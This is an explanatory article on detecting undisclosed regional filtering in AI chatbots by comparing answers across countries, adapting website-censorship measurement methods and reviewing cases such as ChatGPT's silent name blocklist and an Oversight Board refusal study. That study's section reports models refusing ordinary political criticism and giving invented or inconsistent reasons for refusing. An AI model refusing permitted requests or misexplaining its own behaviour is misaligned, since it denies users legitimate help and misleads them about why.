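# Detecting undisclosed regional filtering in AI chatbots by asking the same questions from different countries

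## How censorship measurement finds a blocked website

Internet censorship measurement is the branch of network research that identifies which websites and online services people in a given country cannot reach, and what stops them. In the basic method, a computer inside the country requests a page, another requests the same page from a place where researchers expect no blocking, and software compares the results.

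AI chatbots pose a similar problem. A company can apply a regional filter to its chatbot, refusing a question or changing the answer only for users it believes are in certain countries, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. In principle, researchers should be able to expose the filter with the same comparison, by sending the chatbot the same questions from many countries and looking for countries where the answers differ from the rest. How well this works depends on how closely a chatbot resembles a website, and even websites have proved hard to compare.

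In censorship measurement, a vantage point is the place a test request is sent from, along with the network connection and, if the service requires one, the account used to send it. The control is the same request sent from a place where no filtering is expected.

*A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (Wendzel, Volpert and colleagues, 2025) classifies censorship partly by where it happens. Software on the user's device can block a site, network equipment can drop or redirect traffic, and the server that holds the content can withhold it. The survey also distinguishes overt censorship, which informs the user, from covert censorship, which produces a misleading error. Most measurement tools look for interference in the network, but a chatbot's regional filter normally runs on the server, and its operator decides how covert it is.

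### One test, step by step

Web Connectivity is a well-documented test for blocked websites from the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a nonprofit that grew out of the Tor Project, which makes an anonymity network. People around the world run OONI's free app, OONI Probe, on their own phones and computers. OONI has published more than two billion network measurements since 2012, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

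OONI's guide to interpreting its data describes a test of Twitter from a Mexican network on 19 March 2023. The app first identified the Domain Name System (DNS) resolver in use, which belonged to the internet provider. A resolver is a server that looks up a website's name and returns the numerical IP address a computer needs to connect. The app then looked up Twitter's name and received four addresses, all of them Twitter's own. Next it connected to those addresses using TCP, the protocol that sets up a channel between two machines. For an encrypted site, the two machines also complete a TLS handshake, which establishes the encryption. Finally, the app requested the page over HTTP and recorded the status code (200 means success, 403 means forbidden), the headers and the body.

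A control server on an uncensored network makes the same lookup, connection and request, and the software compares the two records. OONI's *Web Connectivity* page gives the rules. DNS answers that do not match suggest DNS tampering. If the connection fails only on the volunteer's side, something may be blocking the IP address. A failed request or a different status code is also enough to raise suspicion. If both sides received a page, the software flags it only when the page lengths differ by more than a certain percentage and neither the header names nor the titles match. Ordinary pages change a little from one request to the next, so flagging any one of these differences alone would cause too many false alarms.

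Identifying the resolver can change how a result is interpreted. OONI describes a measurement from Australia in which the BBC's site appeared to be blocked. The volunteer's device was in Australia but used a Russian resolver, which did the blocking. A vantage point is a path through particular machines, and its country label may describe only part of that path.

No app can test every website, so OONI Probe uses test lists, which are public lists of sites to check. The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, hosts them, and anyone can propose additions. Each volunteer's app uses a global list and a list for the country it is in. The sites fall into 30 categories, including news media, human rights and pornography. OONI includes pornography because internet providers are more likely to block it, which can reveal the blocking techniques they use. Unlike a blocklist, which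 contains sites a government has banned, a test list contains mostly sites that are accessible when added, so researchers can detect when one becomes blocked.

### Anomaly and confirmed block

When the two records disagree, OONI labels the result an anomaly, meaning an unexplained difference from the control. It uses the word "confirmed" only for two situations that its software can recognise without doubt. In the first, the internet provider serves a block page, a notice that access is barred, which appears in place of the site and often cites the law. In the second, the DNS answer contains an address that OONI already associates with censorship. People review these pages and addresses by hand and store them in a database as fingerprints, and the software checks new results against them.

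Two of the guide's examples show how confirmed blocking differs from an ordinary anomaly. On 19 March 2023, a lookup of Instagram on an Iranian network returned 10.10.34.35, a private address that hosts the Iranian block page, so the blocking counts as confirmed. On 13 February 2023, a test of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle from Pakistan got a correct address and a working connection, but the connection failed right after the first message of the TLS handshake. That message carries the site's name unencrypted, so the failure is consistent with equipment that reads site names and cuts off connections to unwanted sites. A bad line can also drop a connection, so the result remains an anomaly.

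OONI recommends comparing many measurements to see whether the same site fails in the same way on the same network over time. A test of Facebook from Myanmar on 4 February 2021 found the correct addresses, but they did not respond. One such timeout proves little, but most tests of the site from Myanmar that month also showed anomalies.

False positives, results that wrongly indicate blocking, have several ordinary causes. The volunteer's network may be unstable or the website's server unreliable. Large sites keep copies of their pages around the world, and a resolver often supplies the address of the nearest copy, so a volunteer and a control can receive different addresses without any tampering. Many sites also show different content in different countries, which OONI warns makes page comparisons especially error-prone. This is also a problem for comparing chatbots by their text.

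### Testing without volunteers

Volunteers are hard to recruit in many of the countries that matter most, and the tests can put them at risk. *Censored Planet* (Sundara Raman, Shenoy and colleagues, 2020) describes a platform that needs no volunteers. It combines four techniques to run tests from outside a country, using machines already in the country's network, such as routers and public servers.

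Augur checks whether a router in the country and a website can exchange packets. It needs a router that numbers its outgoing packets from a single running counter. The researchers' machine reads the counter, then sends the website a connection request with the router's address forged as the sender. The website replies to the router, the router answers this unexpected reply, and its counter goes up. If a later reading doesn't show this increase, something is probably blocking packets between the router and the website.

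Satellite sends lookups to open DNS resolvers in the country and compares their answers with those of trusted resolvers elsewhere. Quack sends a packet containing the name of a sensitive website to an echo server, which returns whatever it receives. If the packet repeatedly fails to come back while harmless packets sent before and after it do, equipment along the path is reacting to the name. Hyperquack does something similar with ordinary web servers. It first requests made-up sites that the server does not host, to learn its normal reply, and then requests a sensitive site by name. A block page, reset or timeout in place of the normal reply indicates a censor along the path.

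With these techniques the platform covered 2,000 sites a week from more than 95,000 vantage points in 221 countries and territories. Many flagged results were wrong. Between August 2018 and March 2020 the platform made 21.8 billion measurements, of which the team discarded 1.2 billion for technical failures. About 1.5 billion of the rest looked like blocking. The team then grouped the returned pages by similarity and labelled each new group by hand, finding 308 groups of block pages and 149 of potential false positives. This review removed around 500 million results, a third of everything flagged, even though the team had already used control measurements. Bot checks by Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, were a frequent source of error. According to Censored Planet's documentation, the platform has collected more than 60 billion data points in total.

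None of the four techniques would detect filtering by a chatbot's server, because they look for interference between the user and the site. Quack and Hyperquack never contact the tested site, Satellite only looks up its address, and Augur only checks whether a connection can be made. Detecting a filter on the server requires sending the server a question that appears to come from a country where the filter applies.

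*ICLab* (Akhavan Niaki, Cho and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to what a chatbot test requires. Its 281 vantage points covered 62 countries. Of the vantage points, 264 were servers run by commercial virtual private networks (VPNs), which send a customer's traffic onto the internet from a server in another place, and 17 were volunteers' devices. The team checked the VPN servers' advertised locations. A control node on an American academic network repeated every measurement. Between January 2017 and September 2018 the platform made 53.9 million measurements and found 3,602 blocked addresses in 60 countries.

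Measuring through VPNs is convenient but can miss censorship. VPN servers are in commercial data centres, where internet providers may censor less than they do on home connections, so ICLab's figures are a lower bound. OONI advises its volunteers to switch VPNs off during a test, because the app would otherwise measure the VPN's network, which is probably uncensored.

ICLab's rules for avoiding false positives depend on knowledge of censors' habits. If a site's name leads to one operator's network from the vantage point and another's from the control, a censor may have forged the answer, or the site may have a copy nearby. Censors tend to point many blocked sites at the same few addresses, so ICLab counts tampering only when a set of sites shares one address from the vantage point but spreads over more than 11 networks from the control. When checked against block pages and missing replies,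 this rule produced roughly one false positive in 10,000.

A censor can also use packet injection, which means slipping a forged packet into a connection so that it arrives before the website's real reply. Akhavan Niaki and colleagues recorded 19.5 million apparent injections, but after filtering they could definitely attribute only 143,225 of them, or 0.7%, to censorship. They could class millions of others only as "probable" network errors.

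They also found that the choice of test list affects which type of content appears most censored in a country. In Saudi Arabia, pornography made up 70% of the censored addresses on a list of globally popular sites. On the list of sites sensitive in that country, news was the largest category, at 54%. The results of a chatbot test similarly depend on which questions it asks.

### When the website does the blocking

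On the older, unencrypted web, an internet provider could block a single news article. On an encrypted site, it can see which site a user visits but not which page, so, as OONI explains, it has to block the whole site or none of it. Similarly, a network operator can block a chatbot service but not individual questions in an encrypted conversation. Blocking those requires control of the server or the user's own software.

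The nearest precedent for regional filtering in chatbots is geoblocking, in which a website itself blocks visitors from certain countries. Sanctions, licensing terms and local laws are common reasons. *Exploring Server-side Blocking of Regions* (2018), which drew on social media and web forums, identifies fear of fraud and hacking from a region and the high cost of doing business there as two other prominent reasons. A website can therefore block a region out of commercial caution, without any government involvement.

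*403 Forbidden* (McDonald, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) was the first large measurement of the practice. It focused on content delivery networks (CDNs), companies such as Cloudflare and Akamai that serve pages on behalf of many websites and let those websites block whole countries with a setting. A trial with rented servers in 16 countries produced 1,068 apparent block pages. When the team opened each of them in an ordinary browser, 286 (27%) were false alarms. All of these came from Akamai, which shows the same page to suspected bots and had shown it in response to the automated test.

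For the main study the team sent requests through home computers in 177 countries, using a commercial service, and tested 8,003 popular sites from which it had removed risky categories. The procedure had several stages:

1. Request every site three times from every country.
2. In the 20 countries where an early trial had found the most block pages, pick out pages at least 30% shorter than the longest version of the same page. This gave 24,381 suspects.
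3. Sort the suspects by their wording into 119 groups, and examine each group by hand to find block pages.
4. Search the whole data set for the pages that openly attribute the refusal to the visitor's location.
5. Wherever such a page had appeared, request the site 20 more times, and accept the case only if at least 80% of all 23 requests met the block page.

There were 596 cases, involving 100 sites and 165 countries. Syria had the most blocked sites, with 71, followed by Iran with 67 and by Sudan and Cuba with 66 each. All four countries were under American sanctions. In a second sample, drawn from CDN customers among the million most popular sites, 4.4% of sites blocked at least one country.

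Repeating the requests was useful, because the 80% threshold removed 77 cases, or 11.4%. Even among sites that openly declare their geoblocking, just under half of the site-country pairs did not show the block page on every request, perhaps because of a company firewall on the home computer's network or a wrong guess at its location. One South African retailer's site showed a block page in 33 countries on all three initial requests and in none of them several days later. The policy had probably changed in between, and in a slower study that change could easily have looked like a difference between countries.

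Cloudflare then gave McDonald and colleagues its records of the country rules its customers had set in July 2018. Censorship researchers rarely get such data to check their results against. The records roughly confirmed the measurements, but they also showed that enterprise customers blocked North Korea more often than any other country, on 16.5% of their sites. The researchers had missed this because they had no vantage point there.

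The team also found signs of geoblocking, which a reader could mistake for state censorship, in OONI's data for 97 sites, 9% of the global test list. Worse, a server can also block the control request, even when it comes from a free country. OONI's control requests had often travelled over the Tor network, which many sites refuse. Among measurements of sites on Akamai and Cloudflare, the control received a 403 error in 36,028 cases, compared with 14,380 in which only the volunteer's request was blocked.

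The study counted only sites that denied access entirely and said why, so it could not capture the kinds of restriction that matter most for chatbots. McDonald and colleagues note that a site can also remove a feature or change a price for some visitors without telling them, which they judge much harder to measure. They add that large companies that cooperate with a censoring government more often filter content selectively than block access entirely.

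Kumar, Virkud and colleagues (2022) studied such partial differences in mobile apps. In *A Large-scale Investigation into Geodifferences in Mobile Apps*, they tried to download 5,684 popular apps from Google Play, the main shop for Android apps, in 26 countries. Because about 1.1% of the apps received an update on an average day, they fetched the apps in batches, downloading each batch from all the countries within 24 hours. They used a separate Google account for each country and repeated every failed download until two attempts in a row gave the same error.

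The error messages gave little indication of why an app was unavailable, so the team worked out what they meant from known cases. LinkedIn, which Google had removed in Russia at the government's request, returned "Item not found" there. Skype Lite, which Microsoft offers only in India, returned a message about unsupported purchases in other countries. The team then published its own app, blocked it in selected countries, and got the message about unsupported purchases in exactly those countries. The team could then distinguish apps that Google had removed from apps that their developers had restricted.

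Of the 5,385 apps that the team could download from at least one country, 3,672 were unavailable in at least one other. Tunisia had 2,681 unavailable apps, Iran 2,256 and the United States 300. Developers had blocked 2,419 apps in at least one country, while government requests accounted for only 61. The Tunisian figure is uncertain because 1,819 apps failed to download there with an encryption error on every attempt. The team counted these apps as unavailable, although network interference might have caused the error.

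Kumar and colleagues also found 596 apps that were available in several countries but differed between them. Some requested extra permissions, contained additional advertising trackers or used unencrypted communication only in certain countries. A later study, *Code Speaks Louder*, compares the program code of 21,120 Android apps in ten countries, because apps can have matching permissions and privacy policies but different code. Alecci, Ruiz Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Hidden Geographic Disparities in Android Apps*, examine what they call GeoTwins, separate apps from different regions that do much the same thing. These methods rely on an app file that stays the same while researchers analyze it, whereas a chatbot produces an answer only when someone asks a question.

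### What happens between a question and an answer

A deployed chatbot is a chain of components, and the language model is only one of them. The model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text. It generates an answer in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. For each piece, it computes the probability of every possible continuation, and the software picks one, usually at random, weighted by probability.

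The operator places a system prompt, which the user normally does not see, before the user's message. It sets the tone, lists things to avoid, and may include the date or the user's location. Many services add an input filter, a separate program that checks the message before the model answers and can reject it. An output filter checks the answer while the model is writing it or just before the user sees it, and can delete or replace the text. A chatbot with web search also sends queries to a search engine and gives the model the pages it finds to use in the answer.

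A regional filter could be in any of these parts. The operator could write a country's rules into the system prompt, give an input filter a different list of forbidden terms for each country, restrict the search results, or connect users in one place to a different model. A tester outside the company sees only the final text.

The same parts of a chatbot can make its answers vary without a regional filter. The model picks words partly at random, and a different word in the first sentence can change the rest of the answer. Turning the randomness down does not always remove the variation, because the servers process many users' requests together and tiny rounding differences can change which word is picked when two are almost equally likely. Search results change by the hour and, for reasons unrelated to filtering, by country. Companies update their models without notice and test new versions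 on some of their users. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may answer two accounts differently even in the same location. A question near the limit of what the model will discuss may get a full answer on one attempt and a refusal on the next.

Website tests assume that, without interference, the same request returns nearly the same result everywhere. Local editions and nearby copies of sites weaken this assumption, so the platforms need many rules and a lot of manual sorting, but it holds well enough for a single control to be informative. It fails for chatbots, which can answer the same question differently even when it is asked twice from the same place. Testers therefore need many repetitions and some statistics to measure how much answers vary in one place before they can interpret a difference between two countries. McDonald and colleagues could require a block page in 80%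 of requests because a geoblock should appear every time, whereas a chatbot's regional filter may only make occasional refusals frequent.

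## What counts as undisclosed regional filtering

A chatbot provider filters by region when it applies a rule that withholds or changes part of an answer for users it believes are in a particular jurisdiction. The filtering is undisclosed if the provider has neither announced the rule publicly nor indicated it to the user in the answer. Testers can easily mistake other things for undisclosed regional filtering, and most well-known cases of restricted chatbots don't meet the full definition.

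### Blocked services, missing features and local versions

On 10 January 2026 Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Malaysia did the same the next day. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reported that people had been using it to make sexualised images of women and children. Such a block prevents all access to the service, so there are no answers to compare. States normally impose these blocks through internet providers, and an ordinary test for blocked websites can detect them.

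Providers also withhold whole services by region. OpenAI did not open Dots, its always-on AI assistant, to consumers in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland until 2 December 2026, and wallet payments still work only in the United States, according to *오픈AI 챗GPT Dots, 유럽 소비자에게 처음 열렸지만 결제 기능은 미국에 묶였다* (송, 2026). Like offering an app only in some countries, this is a regional restriction but not a filter on answers.

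A missing feature is harder to classify, because it can affect what the chatbot answers. Since August 2026 OpenAI has offered business customers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) "inference residency", which runs the model on computers inside the country. The option supports only GPT-5.2, and customers who choose it lose image generation, internal search and some memory functions, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*. An employee in Dubai may therefore get a different answer than a colleague in London gets, because an older model produced it. A comparison of the two answers would show a difference even though nobody has written a rule about content.

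Some changes to an answer are also harmless to the user. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a trial version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows local curricula and teaching methods. A chatbot also adapts to the user's location when it gives the local emergency number or explains how a tax rule applies there. A change counts as filtering when people in one jurisdiction cannot get information or help that the same request brings elsewhere. Testers therefore have to judge what an answer contains as well as whether it differs.

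### An announced geoblock

X, the social network that includes Grok, responded to the scandal on 14 January 2026 with two restrictions. It stopped users in all countries from having the Grok account edit pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. It also began to geoblock the generation of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to the statement Kapoor quotes.

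A comparison between countries could detect only the geoblock, because the editing ban applied everywhere. X announced the geoblock, so it does not count as undisclosed. But X named no countries, so users had to work out from their own country's law whether the restriction applied to them. Testing from many countries could show where Grok blocks the image. Researchers can also use an announced filter to check that a test works.

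### A silent block on certain names

In late 2024 users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name David Mayer. Cuthbertson (2024), reporting from Britain in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name*, wrote that the chat ended with the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and users had to open a new one to continue. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* describes the same error with the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024), which Zittrain directs, published a screenshot of the error.

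An Ars Technica article reproduced in the AI Incident Database attributes the error to a hard-coded filter that stops the model's output before it reaches the user. *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (Willison, 2024) lists six affected names and notes that many belong to people who had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had settled with OpenAI out of court. Another was Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert who had written about using European privacy law to make OpenAI delete his data. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* suggests that OpenAI responded to that request by blocklisting his name.

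The block was silent, because the error message gave no reason, but it does not seem to have been regional. Users in Britain and the United States got the same error, which is consistent with a single blocklist for everyone, although a few reports cannot rule out exceptions elsewhere. If Techdirt is right about Scorza, one region's law led to a restriction on users far outside that region.

Comparing answers from different countries can't reveal a restriction that applies to everyone. If researchers had asked about Scorza from 50 countries, they would have gotten the same error in each. The filter was exposed by comparing the consumer app with OpenAI's application programming interface (API), through which developers send requests to the model from their own software. Willison notes that the names caused no trouble in the API, so the fault had to be in the app.

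ChatGPT could soon output "David Mayer" again but still failed on other names, according to a comment in the forum thread *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer?*. Such a change during testing could also have misled a regional comparison, as with the South African retailer whose geoblock disappeared within several days.

### Refusals about a country and refusals in a country

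In July 2026, the Oversight Board, an independent body of experts that reviews Meta's decisions about content, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* The study examines whether language models are less willing to criticise governments that punish criticism. Readers could easily take this study of political refusals for evidence of regional filtering.

In March 2026 the Board sent seven kinds of request to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two asked for political criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether the user should support a leader, and two for material that justified or satirised violence. The targets were leaders, offices, institutions and governments in ten jurisdictions. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which the Board classed as restrictive, actively enforce laws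 against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US, which it classed as permissive, have no such laws or hardly enforce them. The Board repeated each request five times and obtained 13,524 of a possible 14,000 answers. It attributed the missing 476 to technical failures.

All the requests were in English and came from an IP address in Australia. They went through Google's and Microsoft's cloud APIs to models hosted mostly in the United States. The team switched off the cloud services' extra content filters. It counted both open refusals and answers that dodged the task, such as a limerick with no criticism in it, as refusals. Software based on a language model sorted the answers, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a test sample of 390.

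The models refused 34% of requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive jurisdictions, compared with 14% for the permissive ones. There was no significant difference for the other requests. The models refused to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups, and they refused the violent requests 92% of the time for restrictive jurisdictions and 94% for permissive ones. The averages for flyers and limericks conceal large differences between models:

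| Model | Refusals, permissive jurisdictions | Refusals, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Laws against criticism only partly explain the pattern. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions, although the Board classed it as permissive. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% of those about the other four permissive jurisdictions. (The Board's table on Taiwan seems to mislabel the figures for six other models, which match the averages in its text only when reordered.) Board member Nicolas Suzor writes that the cause is unknown. His *An Export We Don't Want* adds that inadequate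 checks by the companies could explain many of the effects, without any deliberate censorship.

These differences are between the countries the requests were about. All the requests were sent from Australia, and the Board states that it did not try to measure the effect of the user's location. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, refused all five requests for a flyer criticising King Vajiralongkorn of Thailand. If a tester in Bangkok sent the same request and also got five refusals, that would show a restriction Australians face too, not a filter specific to users in Thailand. The Board is concerned that restrictive laws in some countries may be limiting what people far outside them can get from a model.

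The study also didn't test the places where a regional filter is most likely to be. The Board wanted to test the underlying models, so it avoided consumer apps and turned off the optional filters around the models. A similar study in 2024 would have missed ChatGPT's block on certain names, which did not affect the API.

Its results are still useful for choosing questions. Models refuse violent requests sent from Australia so often that a regional filter could hardly raise the refusal rate, so requests that a model normally fulfils are a better choice. From Australia, both Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick produced a flyer criticising President Erdogan on all five attempts, so repeated refusals from Turkey would be easy to notice.

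American regulators are concerned about another kind of hidden restriction that may not vary by region. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) describes how the Federal Trade Commission sought comments in July 2026 on a proposed policy statement about companies that "surreptitiously" train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. If a company served one such model worldwide, comparing answers from different countries would not reveal the distortion, because users everywhere would receive it.

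### What a provider has to disclose

Companies can disclose restrictions in very general terms. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, mentions classifiers, blocklists and the blocking of certain search results. It says that OpenAI considers legal requirements when acting against content, and it links to pages on British, Australian and Brazilian law, but it does not list what ChatGPT withholds in each country. A user in Turkey could learn from it that restrictions are possible, but not whether any apply there. If such a page counted as an announcement, almost no filter would be undisclosed. An adequate announcement has to identify the kind of content restricted and the basis for restricting it in some places, as X did for Grok's images.

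The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish more detailed reports. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its web search and several other services. The accompanying data give the number of orders from national authorities, notices from users and others about violations, and measures OpenAI took on its own initiative. These measures include removing content, closing accounts and warning users, and the data group them by type of violation, method of detection and type of restriction. In 2025, OpenAI received no orders from member states to act against illegal content or provide information.

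That means a formal order under the Act would not have caused any difference between ChatGPT's answers in Hungary and Austria that year. But a company can introduce a regional rule without receiving an order. The cover letter mentions a breakdown by country for orders but not for answers that ChatGPT withheld, and it covers only the EU.

The most direct way to tell users about filtering would be a notice in the answer. On 6 February 2026, in the same statement that describes the Estonian trial, OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would indicate "in each model response" any content omitted because of legal requirements. The notice would give the type of information and the reason for removing it, without revealing the content. OpenAI also promised to identify added information, and said that localisation may affect language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". In *Our approach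 to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI also committed never to use system messages, the instructions it adds to a conversation, to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity.

Even a careful notice confirms that a company has removed something, which can reveal part of what the company meant to conceal. One commenter in the forum thread about David Mayer called this the "redactor's dilemma." For example, if ChatGPT said it had left out information about a named person for legal reasons, the user would learn that the person probably has a legal complaint.

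OpenAI's promise of notices builds on its *Model Spec* (2025), the public document that sets out how its models should behave. The *Model Spec* commits the company to transparency about significant changes made because of local laws, but only in products it offers directly to consumers. OpenAI encourages, but does not require, developers who use its API and organisations that manage their own ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the same principles. The promise of notices also covers only legal requirements. Its wording would not clearly oblige OpenAI to tell users if it withheld an answer after informal pressure from a ministry, or out of the commercial caution that leads some websites to geoblock whole countries. The Oversight Board recommends broader notices that would also cover company policy and informal government pressure, and would name the jurisdiction and the restriction.

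Text that resembles a notice may not come from the provider. In a request sent from Australia, the Board asked Gemini 3 Pro for a flyer against the Thai king. The model declined, saying it could not violate lèse-majesté laws, which forbid insulting a monarch. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes explained its refusals by saying that it did not write such flyers about any political leader, yet it wrote them about Donald Trump and King Charles III on every attempt. The Board warns that models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable, so a tester who finds a legal reason in an answer has to find out whether the provider added it or the model made it up. Fixed wording that appears in the same place every time would be good evidence of a real notice.

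### The planned version for the UAE

On the day OpenAI made its promise, the news site Semafor reported that the company was working on a special version of ChatGPT with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate chaired by the brother of the UAE's president. According to *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026), this version would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might come with content restrictions. One person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would express a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI planned to further train an existing model because building a new one would cost too much.

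OpenAI officials told Semafor that the version was for the UAE's government. Ordinary users there would keep the global ChatGPT. OpenAI would adapt it only where Emirati law prohibits certain content, and would notify users when that happened. Albergotti gives the hypothetical example of a country that bans promoting LGBTQ+ content, where a user who asks about gay rights might see a message that the request violates local law.

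A tester in Dubai with the ordinary app could therefore check whether the promised notices appear. The promise probably doesn't cover the government version, because OpenAI would not be offering it directly to consumers. An outside tester would also struggle to get an account for that version.

OpenAI's ties with the UAE have grown since then. It introduced inference residency in August, and on 2 November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed several agreements in Abu Dhabi. The most prominent was a partnership with G42 and the state oil company to use AI across the oil company's operations (Al-Monitor, *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push*, 2026). Others concerned government services and education (The National, *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education*, 2026). A senior official told The National that the partnership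 on government services had begun early in the year (Essaid, *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, 2026). It remains unclear whether officials now use the version that Semafor described, and with what restrictions.

### What would break the promise

OpenAI would break its promise if the consumer version of ChatGPT left something out in one country because of a legal requirement without telling the user. A tester can observe the omission and the missing notice, but not the reason. OpenAI could reply that the model declined by chance or was following a worldwide policy. Repeated requests can test the first explanation, and full answers from other countries would count against the second. To show that a legal requirement caused the omission, the tester would normally need other evidence, such as a published court order or a company statement.

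Inconsistent notices would be stronger evidence of undisclosed filtering. Suppose testers send the same question 20 times from one country, and ChatGPT leaves out the same information each time but displays a legal notice in only 12 answers. If the notices are genuine, a legal restriction exists, and the other eight answers break the promise to indicate it in each response. A notice that gave no reason, or did not identify the type of information removed, would also fall short of that promise.

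If a localised ChatGPT kept every fact but presented a dispute more favourably to the local government, OpenAI would have no omission to disclose, but the change would conflict with its commitment that localisation does not affect the balance of facts. Testers would have to compare the content of many answers to detect the change, since none of them would be a refusal.

### The inference from a difference to a filter

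To conclude that a provider applies an undisclosed regional filter, testers need evidence for five premises:

1. **They sent the same request from every vantage point.** The wording, the language and any earlier messages in the conversation were identical, and the requests went to the same product.
2. **Only the location differed.** The accounts had the same type of subscription, settings and stored memories, and the testers sent the requests at about the same time.
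3. **The answers differ beyond chance.** The difference between countries is larger than the variation among repeated requests from one place.
4. **No other location-dependent cause explains the difference.** Possible causes include a different model, a missing feature and local search results. A model may also become more cautious when it knows the user's country, even if the provider has made no rule about it.
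5. **The provider disclosed nothing.** It did not announce the restriction in public, and the answers contained no genuine notice of it.

Together the premises make a filter the most likely explanation, but they do not prove that one exists. Nobody outside the company can list every way location might affect an answer, so the fourth premise is always open to challenge. An admission by the company or a leaked copy of its rules would be more direct evidence.

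## What location means to a chatbot

A chatbot provider infers a user's country from location signals, such as the user's IP address, phone number and billing address, and these can disagree. A Turkish student in Melbourne may have an Australian IP address, a Turkish phone number and an app set to Turkish. If internet providers in Turkey block a website, the student can still open it in Melbourne, because the block affects only requests that cross Turkish networks. But a chatbot's regional filter for Turkey might still apply to the student in Melbourne, depending on which signal the provider uses.

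### Why the tester has to be a user

Remote techniques such as Quack and Hyperquack rely on equipment along the network path that reacts to a site's name. A chatbot's filter runs on the provider's servers, after they decrypt the question. If researchers sent a forbidden question to an echo server in a country, the server would return it unchanged even if the chatbot refused to answer it for anyone there.

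Remote techniques use other people's routers, resolvers and echo servers, which cannot sign in to a chatbot and ask it questions. The tester has to do that, as an ordinary user would.

Batke and Edelson, in *Service-Level Censorship*, point out that much of what people in China send online never reaches the Great Firewall, the filtering system at the country's digital border, because it stays within domestic services and is censored by the companies that run them. They add that a Chinese chatbot gives more censored answers on a cloud server in China, where a separate mechanism checks questions and answers, than on a foreign server without that mechanism. A tester using a copy hosted abroad would therefore miss that filter, whatever country they appeared to be in.

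Testing as a user also limits what researchers can find. Some chat apps store their list of banned words in the app itself, and researchers can extract it by reverse-engineering the software. When the list is on a server, they can only send sample messages and record what happens, so they find only the banned words they thought to try.

One thing is easier than with websites. Because the provider acts on signals, a tester can sometimes supply a country's signals without going there.

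### The signals and the rules they could feed

The rules in this table are hypothetical. Each would make a chatbot apply a list of topics restricted in Turkey.

| Signal | Whom the rule would affect | What a tester has to change |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | Anyone connecting from a Turkish address | The network connection |
| Account country | Holders of accounts the provider assigns to Turkey, wherever they are | The account, and sometimes its history |
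| Phone number | People who registered with a Turkish number | The number used at registration |
| App store region | People who installed the version from the Turkish store | The store account |
| Billing address | Subscribers who pay from Turkey | The payment details |
| Device location | People whose phones report a position in Turkey | The phone's position |
| Interface language | Anyone using the app in Turkish | The language setting |
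| Location stated in the conversation | Anyone who mentions living in Turkey | The wording of the question |

Providers collect most of these signals. According to OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company receives users' IP addresses, countries and time zones, along with the contact and payment details in their accounts. It estimates a user's general area from information such as the IP address to detect unusual logins and "to provide more accurate responses". Some of its services also let users share a GPS position. OpenAI lists complying with legal obligations as one of its uses of personal data, so under the policy it could use any of these signals to apply a country's law. The policy does not specify whether it does.

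Google always collects location data from Gemini app users, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). By default, it uses the general area of the user's IP address or the home or work address saved in their Google account. With permission, it also uses the device's precise location. Gemini may receive that location from another service, such as Google Maps, even when the precise location setting in the Google app is off. A tester who connects through a foreign network but signs in with a personal account could therefore still appear to be in their home country. When someone uses Gemini without signing in, Google does not link the data to an account, which removes several signals.

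An account's country can also depend on its history. Google assigns a new account to the region where the user created it. Once the account is a year old, Google goes by the region where the person usually uses its services, so Google can take about a year to register a move. The region determines which version of the terms applies and which region-specific requirements Google follows. A long-standing Australian account would remain Australian during a week of Gemini tests in Istanbul, and could come under different rules from a Turkish account used in the same hotel. Testers therefore need accounts created in the country they are studying.

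Testers also need accounts with little history. Google says that, with certain settings on, its search and shopping services may give AI responses relevant to an area the user has searched from before.

Store regions are also connected to billing. A Google Play account's country appears in the user's payments profile, and Google advises waiting at least 48 hours for a change to take effect. A tester who starts immediately after switching countries may still be using the old region. GreatFire's *China's New Effort to Achieve Cyber Sovereignty* describes how registration by phone number allows Chinese platforms to limit access to people from China or from other specified countries.

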